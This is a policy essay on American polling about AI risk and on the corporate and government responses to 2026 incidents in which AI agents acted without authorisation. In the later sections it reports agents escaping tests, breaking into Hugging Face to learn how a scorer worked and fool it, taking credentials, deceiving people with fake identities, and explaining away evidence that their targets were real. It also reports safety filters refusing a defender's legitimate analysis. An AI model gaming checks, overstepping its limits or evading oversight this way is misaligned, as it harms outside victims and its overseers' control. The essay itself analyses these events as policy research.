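Heavy users are more optimistic about AI, but they want nearly as much regulation as everyone else. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July. Its panel is a random sample of the population, whereas the Rutgers survey relied on volunteers and weighted their answers.

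| | Never used AI in the past month | Used it many times or almost every day |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's impact on the US over ten years to be negative | 54% | 29% |
| Think the government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 63% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% |

The survey can't show whether using AI makes people optimistic or optimistic people use it more. In the British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, using AI made people like it more, so use probably explains some of the difference. In either case, a public that becomes familiar with AI may lose much of its pessimism and still want the government to do more.

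Some people may have cut back on using AI. The share of Annenberg's panel who used it almost every day fell from 22% in the spring to 16% in the summer. School holidays may explain part of the drop, but use fell in every age group, including people over 65. Other surveys show AI use rising over longer periods, so it is too early to call this a lasting decline. Rutgers's figure for the same summer was 27%, which shows how much these estimates depend on the sample and the question. With Annenberg's lower figure, the share of adults who use AI daily and worry about it would be closer to 8% than 13%.

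### Does AI feel like nuclear power?

Slovic's work implies that people will want strict rules for AI if they see it as both dreadful and unknown. Psychologists have rarely asked people to rate AI on Slovic's scales alongside nuclear power and other hazards, and no published study seems to have done this for agents that act on their own. But pollsters have asked about several of the traits those scales measure.

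Public dread of AI looks a lot like dread of nuclear power. Most people think that AI could be catastrophic, and many think that it is hard to control. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, said in a *Newsweek* webinar after the November elections that he had met voters who felt the world was changing faster and was "less and less in their control", but who were not angry about any one thing that AI had done (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

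AI is more familiar than nuclear power, though perhaps not better understood. Rutgers found that 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool and 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. But when asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, respondents got 48% right on average, about what they would get by guessing. Daily users got 49% right, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. AI has also kept surprising people. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 adults with the same title as the September one, found that 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

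However, more information about AI will not necessarily calm people. In the March poll, half of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Given the Rutgers quiz, some of the first group may know less than they think.

AI also offers benefits that people can easily name. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% expected it to help medical research and only 16% expected it to do harm there. Few people in 1979 had comparable hopes for a nearby nuclear reactor. Someone who hopes that AI will find a cure for a parent's illness has a reason to want it slower and safer, but not gone.

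Wiener predicted that the public would worry less than experts about rare catastrophes, while Slovic's work suggests the opposite for AI. Poll results so far fit Slovic's work better. In surveys Pew published in April 2025, 51% of American adults but only 15% of AI experts were more concerned than excited about AI. Pew asked about AI in general rather than extinction, and the experts' views may have changed since. In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called on the leading American AI companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Landymore reports that only 26% of Americans thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt.

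### The top issue for one voter in a hundred

Americans who fear AI seldom vote on it. In July 2026, Pew asked registered voters which one issue they would most like to hear congressional candidates talk about. An open question is a good test of salience because people have to think of the answer themselves. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29% named an economic issue, 9% government ethics and reform, 7% immigration and 5% healthcare. AI was below 4%, the lowest share listed. When Pew asked which party people agreed with on AI policy, 51% said neither, more than for any of the other 11 issues.

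Few senior congressional staffers expected AI to be a top issue for voters in November. When the April 2026 edition of Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* asked them to pick the three issues that would matter most to voters, 93% included inflation and the cost of living, while 6% included AI or data centres. Voters gave AI similarly low priority in Echelon's June poll, where 4% put it first or second. Busy staffers therefore had little electoral reason to spend much time on rogue agents.

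The November elections seemed to confirm this. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which surveyed about 80,000 voters, about four in ten called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. In the webinar that Mills reported on, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option" among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%.

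Yet opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on the same day. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that the issue mattered more than the rankings suggest. In NBC's October poll, only 3% of voters called AI data centres the most important issue, but in its exit polls a majority called them a crucial or major factor in their vote.

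The two NBC results are compatible because a voter can name only one top issue but can call many things a major factor. The exit-poll figure shows that many people were thinking about data centres, while the 3% is a better guide to what might change someone's vote. Reason also notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, although by then candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, which made it hard to stand out.

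A ballot measure can also pass when few voters see the issue as a priority, because it puts the question to everyone who votes, including people who came to vote about grocery prices. A legislator who ignores AI may lose almost no votes over it, but a county can still ban data centres by a large majority. The 41 contests are not a fair sample of the country, because people rarely organise such a vote where nobody objects to data centres. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that big majorities of voters opposed data centres in their own communities.

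It is unclear how much of this opposition comes from fear of AI. In March, Quinnipiac asked opponents about three possible reasons, and 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The poll did not ask about the danger of AI, so it could not measure that motive. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued in the same webinar as Buchanan that broader anxiety about AI affects how people see data centres. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called them "soulless" and wondered whether companies would use them for surveillance.

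Opposition to data centres and concern about AI safety may not be the same attitude, because they vary differently with education. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found that 79% of voters with postgraduate degrees opposed data centres, compared with 37% of those with a high school degree. But in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, highly educated people were less supportive than others of putting safety before innovation.

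Even if fear of AI is behind some of these votes, they offer little protection against rogue agents. A county that blocks a data centre may avoid some noise and water use, but an agent can still run on machines in the next state.

### An off switch at no stated price

Large majorities support precautions when a pollster describes them as sensible and without drawbacks. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, while 6% disagreed. Support was similar among Democrats (88%) and Republicans (83%).

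The question did not specify how the switch would work, who could press it or what else would stop when they did. An off switch could mean anything from withdrawing one model to disconnecting whole networks. Only some of the 86% would accept a network shutdown, and the survey doesn't show how many. People also tend to agree with statements that an interviewer reads to them, which inflates results in this format.

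The institute describes its research as independent, but it has pressed for stronger AI regulation since it began in 2023. It published its full questions and tested several wordings, and pollsters that don't campaign for regulation have found similar majorities. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 86% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. So the sponsor probably didn't create the public's support for precautions. But a sponsor chooses which drawbacks its questions mention, and one that campaigns for regulation has little reason to ask about outages.

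Quinnipiac's phrase "even if it slows down AI development" describes a drawback only for people who like the current pace or want a faster one. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said that AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Support from people who already want AI to slow down therefore doesn't show that they would accept a rule that had a drawback for them.

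Support for drastic measures depends heavily on the alternatives.

| Poll | Drastic option | What else people could choose | Support for the drastic option |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | Ban systems more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Ban systems more powerful than today's | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University, September | Stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated | Three milder options, including slowing down (47%) | 30% |
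| Politico, in Landymore, September | Pause development | Continue, because of the potential benefits | 48% |

In the institute's survey, support for a ban varied by 42 percentage points depending on the alternative offered. The same people answered both questions, so a drop in fear can't explain the difference. Most of them seem to want somebody to be in charge of AI, and they will accept a ban if they aren't offered anything milder. Similarly, 57% preferred a local ban on data centres when the alternative was data centres with no rules for AI, but only 38% did when the alternative came with safety requirements and other protections.

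This makes over-response more likely after a period of under-response. If a legislature has failed for years to pass moderate rules, the public may face a choice between a ban and nothing after a frightening incident, and most will choose the ban. If moderate rules are already in force or ready to pass, the same fear will probably lead people to support them. Voters in the local ballots in November faced the first kind of choice, because they could usually vote for a moratorium but not for a well-regulated data centre.

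None of these pollsters asked people whether they would accept a shutdown that cut off their bank, their hospital's records or their employer's software for a week. The closest they came was asking people to rate the importance of different aims. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said human control was a highly important aim for the government, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. But respondents rated each aim separately, so they didn't have to choose between them.

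Quinnipiac asked in March about a case in which human control could be wasteful. If an AI tool were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human, 81% would still want both the AI and a human to look at their scans, 14% would want only the human and 3% only the AI. People value a human check for its own sake. But survey respondents don't have to pay or wait for a second opinion, so the poll doesn't show how much more they would pay or how much longer they would wait to get one.

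### Before and after July 2026

The incidents of July 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face, gave people a real example of a rogue agent. If people judge risks by how easily examples come to mind, concern about AI should have jumped afterwards. Few pollsters asked the same question before and after that month, but several have tracked opinion over a longer period.

| Question | Earlier | Later |
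|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more harm than good in your day-to-day life? (Quinnipiac University) | 44% in April 2025, then 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
| Does AI do more harm than good? (Gallup) | 31% in 2025 | 39% in 2026 |
| Will AI's impact on the US be negative? (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 42% in February and March 2026 | 39% in June and July 2026 |
| Has the government done too little to regulate AI? (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 65% in February and March 2026 | 68% in June and July 2026 |
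| Do you oppose new data centres in your area? (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 49% in February and March 2026 | 61% in June and July 2026 |

Quinnipiac's question is the best test. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 points in the year before the incidents and then stayed about the same. The March poll's margin of error was 3.3 points. If the September sample was about as large, the polls could have missed a rise of two or three points but probably not a bigger one.

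Annenberg's survey ended on 19 July, so it could have captured only the earliest reactions. It is more useful for explaining the growing opposition to data centres, which in Emerson's polls rose from 42% in December to 63% in July. Among the 1,241 people who answered Annenberg's questions in both spring and summer, opposition to local data centres rose by about 12 points while expectations of AI barely changed. Growing fear of AI is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, and electricity bills are a more likely one.

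Perhaps concern about agents did grow, but questions about AI's overall effect were too broad to detect it. Nobody seems to have asked about autonomous agents or human survival in the same words before and after July. Engagious also found in its August focus groups that many people had never heard about the break-in. People who had long expected something like it learned little from it.

Even if fear had risen in September, the cause would have been hard to identify. In the week before Politico published its poll, an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", and Amodei called for a slowdown. People who became more afraid that month could have been reacting to these warnings from people who build AI rather than to anything an agent had done.

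The incidents don't seem to have turned AI into a voting issue either. In Echelon's June poll, 1% of voters named AI as their top issue, and in Cygnal's November poll, 1% said it drove their vote, though the two firms asked different questions. But the July break-in hit a company most people don't use, and an agent that shut down hospitals would test the public's patience much more.

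## Responses to the rogue agent incidents of 2025 and 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into real companies without anyone's permission, and companies and governments had to decide how to respond. Their decisions are the most direct evidence on whether people over-respond or under-respond to rogue agents. That evidence is limited so far, because the incidents did little harm and governments were still responding in December.

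### Warnings that changed little

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that Chinese state hackers had used its coding agent for 80% to 90% of the work in several successful break-ins. The report made front pages, but the urgency was gone within a month, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay on why some AI incidents lead to action. The biggest response in Washington was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.

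A larger attack drew even less attention. Between December 2025 and February 2026, attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and electoral authorities. AI did about three quarters of the work. The attackers stole hundreds of millions of records, some about victims of domestic violence, so they probably hurt far more people than any known rogue agent has.

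Humans directed both campaigns, so neither involved a rogue agent in the sense used here. The Mexican case came close at one point. The attackers had shown no interest in a large water utility's machinery, but Claude identified it as a valuable target and planned a way to reach it. The plan failed.

Two incidents in April 2026 do fit the definition. Anthropic disclosed that a model called Claude Mythos Preview had escaped from a test environment and, without being asked, posted on public web pages. The disclosure was deep inside a 244-page document, and few people outside the industry noticed. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) recounts how an agent deleted a software company's entire production database that same month.

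Anthropic under-responded to the Mythos escape, even given what it knew in April. A small reaction to a small incident can be right, but this one showed that agents could get out of tests, and Anthropic could have checked at once whether others had. When it searched its records in July, it found three break-ins within two days. Even a small chance of finding something would have justified two days' work. Some of the break-ins may not have happened yet in April, but an earlier search could have led to better controls before they did.

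### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI spent part of the spring and summer testing how well its models could hack, with the usual limits on hacking switched off. In May the agents began swapping tips on an improvised message board. Staff eventually noticed that some had reached the internet, and cleaned up the affected system. The agents then reached the internet again without anyone noticing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*.

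About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to a 91-page analysis by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research (summarised in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce answers to their test, and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had first said that the agents were after the answers.

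The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, 12 days after the main attack began, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the attackers, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

The damage was small. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but it found no sign that they had altered its public models and datasets. The incident was a "deviation", the mildest grade on the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed.

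OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations. In the most serious case, Claude took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Claude had been told that the tests were simulations without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that ran the tests, had left them connected to the internet.

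Six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. A random check of 1,000 runs would have had roughly a 4% chance of finding one, so finding none would have been weak evidence that there were none. The full search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR.

More cases followed within days. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, documented 19 actions that Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took against real people and organisations. These included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and not told them to avoid using it. Meta then disclosed that one of its models, told to attack a fictional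 company, had broken into a real one with the same name.

The agents in all of these incidents count as rogue because nobody authorised attacks on real targets. Anthropic at first described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. A month later, it also blamed the models' recklessness and their tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real.

### What the companies stopped doing

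Hugging Face had the simplest task. It revoked the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines, closed the hole the agents had used and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes. These measures ended the attack and are among the cheapest available against a rogue agent.

OpenAI shut down the unreleased model that had led the attack. It also paused new model training for two weeks and added more monitoring, according to Fortune (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra, and slowed the release. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had these abilities. The company released the model two days later with stronger protections.

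OpenAI has not published what the pause cost. Suppose the pause and the delay together cost $1 billion, and the new controls halved the risk of another incident. If the worst plausible incident would do $20 billion of harm, the pause breaks even when the chance of that incident is 10% (1 ÷ (0.5 × 20)). At $100 billion of harm, the break-even chance is 2%. Nobody knows the real chance, but OpenAI had just failed to notice hundreds of its own agents attacking another company. Running more such agents before it could monitor them properly would have been hard to defend, so the pause was probably not an over-response.

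OpenAI's safety framework may have required a stronger response. It promises to "halt further development" of a model with critical hacking abilities until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* asked in July whether the model that attacked Hugging Face met that threshold, and OpenAI did not reply. Two weeks may have been long enough to meet the promise, but only OpenAI was in a position to judge whether it was.

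Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it first saw signs of trouble, and later paused its riskier training on unreleased models for several weeks. It built a monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to keep agents off the internet by default and to watch them in real time. By 31 August most of the work had resumed, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

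These measures address what went wrong, and most are a small burden compared with the harm an escaped agent might do. Anthropic had already made a more expensive effort in the spring, when it moved about 150 product engineers to work such as security and reliability and froze changes to its training environments for roughly a month. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments. But the effort largely overlooked tests, especially those that contractors ran, which is where the break-ins happened. The spring response was therefore partly misdirected, though public fear can hardly have been the reason, since few people were paying attention.

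Neither company stopped for long. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in mid-August it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Both companies endorsed a letter in which more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to find a way to slow AI down if progress became too fast. Anthropic says such a slowdown needs coordination between government and industry, as one would expect when any company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* accuses the companies of "paying lip service" to the idea while continuing to train and release models.

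### Bills in Congress

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. The text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated 13 July, three days before the public heard of any attack, so the break-in drew attention to an idea that already existed.

The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. They would have to be able to shut the system down, cut off users or suspend particular accounts, and they would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to take "proportionate" action, up to a full shutdown. A company that defied the order could pay up to $20 million a day. It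 could appeal, but would have to obey in the meantime.

Keeping an off switch ready costs much less than using it, so by that yardstick this part of the bill would be justified even if a disaster were very unlikely. The bill also directs officials to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and to consider milder steps such as slowing a system down or moving customers to an earlier version. These steps would give officials some of the intermediate options that players in RAND's exercises lacked.

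But the bill might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill counts an incident only if it happens outside "structured testing", and these agents were being tested. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when they left the controlled environment, but the bill is unclear on this. An order would go to the company that runs the model, so it would do little about copies on other people's machines.

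Other bills range from very mild to drastic. Six House members proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Senator Mark Warner proposed independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, by Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give the government's standards agency a year to write guidance on how organisations can list, identify, monitor and cut off the agents on their networks. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), the guidance would be mandatory for federal agencies and contractors but voluntary for most organisations. The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell network security. It would cost little and deals with a real weakness, since two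 of Anthropic's victims did not know that an agent had got in. Its main fault is that a year is too long to wait for the guidance, because agents improve every few months.

At the other extreme, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intelligence or could overthrow governments, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Sanders's office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

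Whether that would be an over-response depends almost entirely on how bad one thinks the worst outcome is. Leading US companies are projected to spend more than $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Suppose a one-year pause wasted half of that, or $350 billion, and halved the expected harm. The pause would break even at a 70% chance of a $1 trillion loss, an estimate few people would defend, or at a 0.7% chance of a $100 trillion loss. A pause in one country would prevent less harm if developers elsewhere carried on, which is why the bill tells the government to seek international agreements.

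### What was binding by December

Politicians could send letters faster than they could pass laws. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called in OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, for a briefing. The same day 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken the law and ordered it to preserve its records. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic three days later, and Casar wanted the heads of both companies to testify. These steps take almost no effort, win attention and may uncover useful facts, but they don't make any agent easier to stop.

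| Measure | Date in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Export order against two Anthropic models | 12 June | Binding, lifted on 30 June |
| Pauses and new monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic | From July | In effect but voluntary |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Proposal |
| Independent security audits | 23 July | Proposal |
| Attorneys general's demand for records | 3 August | Legal demand, with no new safety rules |
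| Stop Rogue AI Act | September | Proposal, mostly for voluntary standards |
| Sanders–Casar ban and pause | 3 September | Announced as forthcoming |

None of the bills appears to have become law by early December. The year's harshest binding measure came before the break-in at Hugging Face and was unrelated to rogue agents. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including those it employs, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both off for every customer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls using export controls on AI models unprecedented.

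Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's limits. It argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. If so, the order prevented almost none of the harm, and no probability of disaster could justify taking a model away from hundreds of millions of people. But Anthropic had a lot to lose from the order, and the government never published its evidence. Lieu reports that officials thought the models' limits were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks.

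The government's order was probably an over-response if Anthropic described the evidence correctly. Either way, the government had no milder tool ready, and Lieu calls the order a "blunt trade instrument". The order fits Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction that governments will resort to drastic measures that the executive can take alone. Public alarm seems to have played little part in it.

The same administration had acted forcefully against a possible misuse of AI in June, but it was much more restrained after the July incidents, which involved a real loss of control. This is roughly the reverse of what fear of rogue agents would lead one to expect. A White House official said on 23 July that the president's technology adviser was monitoring the situation. At a G20 meeting around the start of September, American officials pressed other countries to take a hands-off approach to AI and avoid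 security rules that could hurt profits.

The European Union already had a binding law, the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine developers that don't comply with these requirements. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing is done in real-world conditions. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, it is least clear about laboratory tests, where most known rogue agents have come from.

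### Too weak, too alarmed, or a stunt

*Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes the most specific case that governments have done too little. It points out that the US government does not oversee models that companies use only internally, even though one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was such a model. Officials mostly learn about incidents when companies choose to disclose them. The federal centre that evaluates advanced AI gets about $10 million a year, while its British counterpart gets about $88 million.

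The yardstick supports CNAS's position on funding. Raising the American centre's budget to $100 million would cost an extra $90 million a year. If the centre's work prevented only 5% of a $100 billion harm, the increase would break even at a 1.8% annual chance of that harm.

The case for compulsory reporting is even stronger, because there is evidence that disclosure works. Anthropic found its own break-ins only because OpenAI had admitted to one. On 25 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, Moran had introduced a bill to require such reports. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) made a similar point about pauses, saying they would do more good before a loss of control than after it.

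Some security experts think the alarm is misplaced. Aviv Nahum, who runs the company Above Security, blamed "preventable security mistakes", not "autonomous rebellion", in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*. Others noted that closer monitoring, or tests on machines with no outside connection, could have stopped the agents or given early warning. These experts are largely right about the causes, particularly in Anthropic's case. But a company that makes avoidable mistakes with a dangerous agent is likely to make more, so the fact that the mistakes were preventable doesn't make another incident less likely. The experts' argument is more useful for deciding which measures to choose, because monitoring is much cheaper than halting development.

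Another group thinks there was nothing to respond to. After Platformer's columnist wrote on the social network Bluesky about OpenAI's agents, several users replied that the attack was a marketing stunt to make the models look powerful. Others said that a statistical system can't have intentions, or that the agents were only copying stories about hackers from their training data.

The marketing theory doesn't fit the order of events. Hugging Face discovered the attack, reported it to the police and published it before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved. OpenAI then had to admit that it had missed the attack, which reflects poorly on a company that wants businesses to trust its agents. It may still have gained something by describing a security failure as a display of "unprecedented" ability, and people should discount such language. Platformer's columnist also rejects the theory, and discloses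 that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's rival.

If an agent steals a company's credentials, the company needs to replace them regardless of the agent's intentions or training data.

### A defender locked out

When Hugging Face began to investigate, it asked leading commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attack. The models refused because their safety filters could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. According to Platformer, the Trump administration had required American companies to limit their models' hacking abilities before it would let them release the models.

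If that is right, a measure against one AI danger hindered the defence against another. OpenAI had switched off these limits for its own test, so they blocked the victim without restraining the attackers. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* describes this as one problem on both sides of the incident.

The practical harm was slight this time. Using GLM-5.2, Hugging Face still finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and it also kept the stolen credentials on its own machines. A hospital without its own AI engineers might not have managed the switch. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against limits on public models, and it advises others to have their own model ready before an attack.

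The limits on hacking do prevent some harm. Anthropic says that the filters on its public models would have blocked everything its agents did in the three incidents. The mistake was having no exception ready for defenders. OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models after the attack. Arranging the same access in advance for hospitals, banks and power companies would cost little more than the staff to verify their identities. Those checks would have to be reliable because criminals could pose as defenders. A government that wants limits on hacking could require AI companies to include an exception for verified defenders.

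### Fewer data centres, same agents

Opponents of data centres have had more success than anyone trying to regulate rogue agents, but their local victories in November do little to stop such agents. A national bill that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed before the July incidents might do more. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the bill would halt construction of AI data centres to give Congress time to write safety rules.

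A national halt on data centre construction could slow the development of more capable agents, since companies need more computing power to train them. It would also give AI companies a reason to accept safety rules, because they could not build until Congress passed some. But existing data centres would keep running. Companies could also build in other countries, which is presumably why the bill would restrict exports of advanced chips to places without AI safety laws.

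The construction halt would be expensive and would at first do nothing about the most urgent weakness, which is that companies don't monitor their agents closely enough. Monitoring rules would be far cheaper, and Congress could pass them without stopping construction. The halt might still be worth the cost if it got Congress to act, but if Congress took years to agree, the country would keep paying for it without having any monitoring rules.

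### Did the warning shot work?

Many people who worry about AI have hoped that a limited accident would frighten governments into preventing a worse one. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that such warning shots probably wouldn't change much. His main example was COVID-19, which had killed millions of people without leading governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though a ban was a simple and obvious precaution whatever had caused the outbreak. He therefore saw little reason to expect governments to respond well to a smaller shock from AI.

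The example is a little weaker now because a May 2025 executive order paused American government funding for the riskiest research of this kind. But the order took five years to come and covered only one country's funding.

Governments' responses in the months after July fit Soares's prediction fairly well. Lawmakers wrote letters and proposed bills, and at least one of the bills was ready before the incident. Axios wrote in September that Washington had been "slow to respond" and that AI bills had gained little traction. The companies' responses fit the prediction less well. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped valuable work for weeks, added controls that would catch many similar escapes, and gave outside investigators access to their records. Those changes make a repeat of the July incident less likely, though both companies could drop them when customers or competitors put pressure on them to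 move faster.

It is still unclear why the July incident got so much more attention than the one in April, when Mythos also escaped from a test. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that presentation matters a great deal. OpenAI called its July incident "unprecedented" in a public announcement, while Anthropic had buried the Mythos escape in a technical document. If presentation explains the difference, the companies can largely decide which incidents frighten people.

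But the July incident also had an outside victim, which went public first. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, notes that companies are under more pressure to disclose an incident when it harms someone else. If an agent did something equally alarming inside its developer's own network, the incident might never become a warning shot. With only two cases to compare, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the victim and how much from the announcement.

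The July incidents also can't show how governments would respond to a disaster. No one died, most people never noticed, and the companies fixed the immediate problem themselves. A legislature that passes nothing in the five months after such an event may be neglecting a serious danger, or it may be working at its usual speed on a problem that most voters rank near the bottom of their concerns. Congress did much less about terrorism before the September 11 attacks than after them.

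The American bills will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to start again. Lieu said in August that the Kill Switch Act had to pass in 2026, according to CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).
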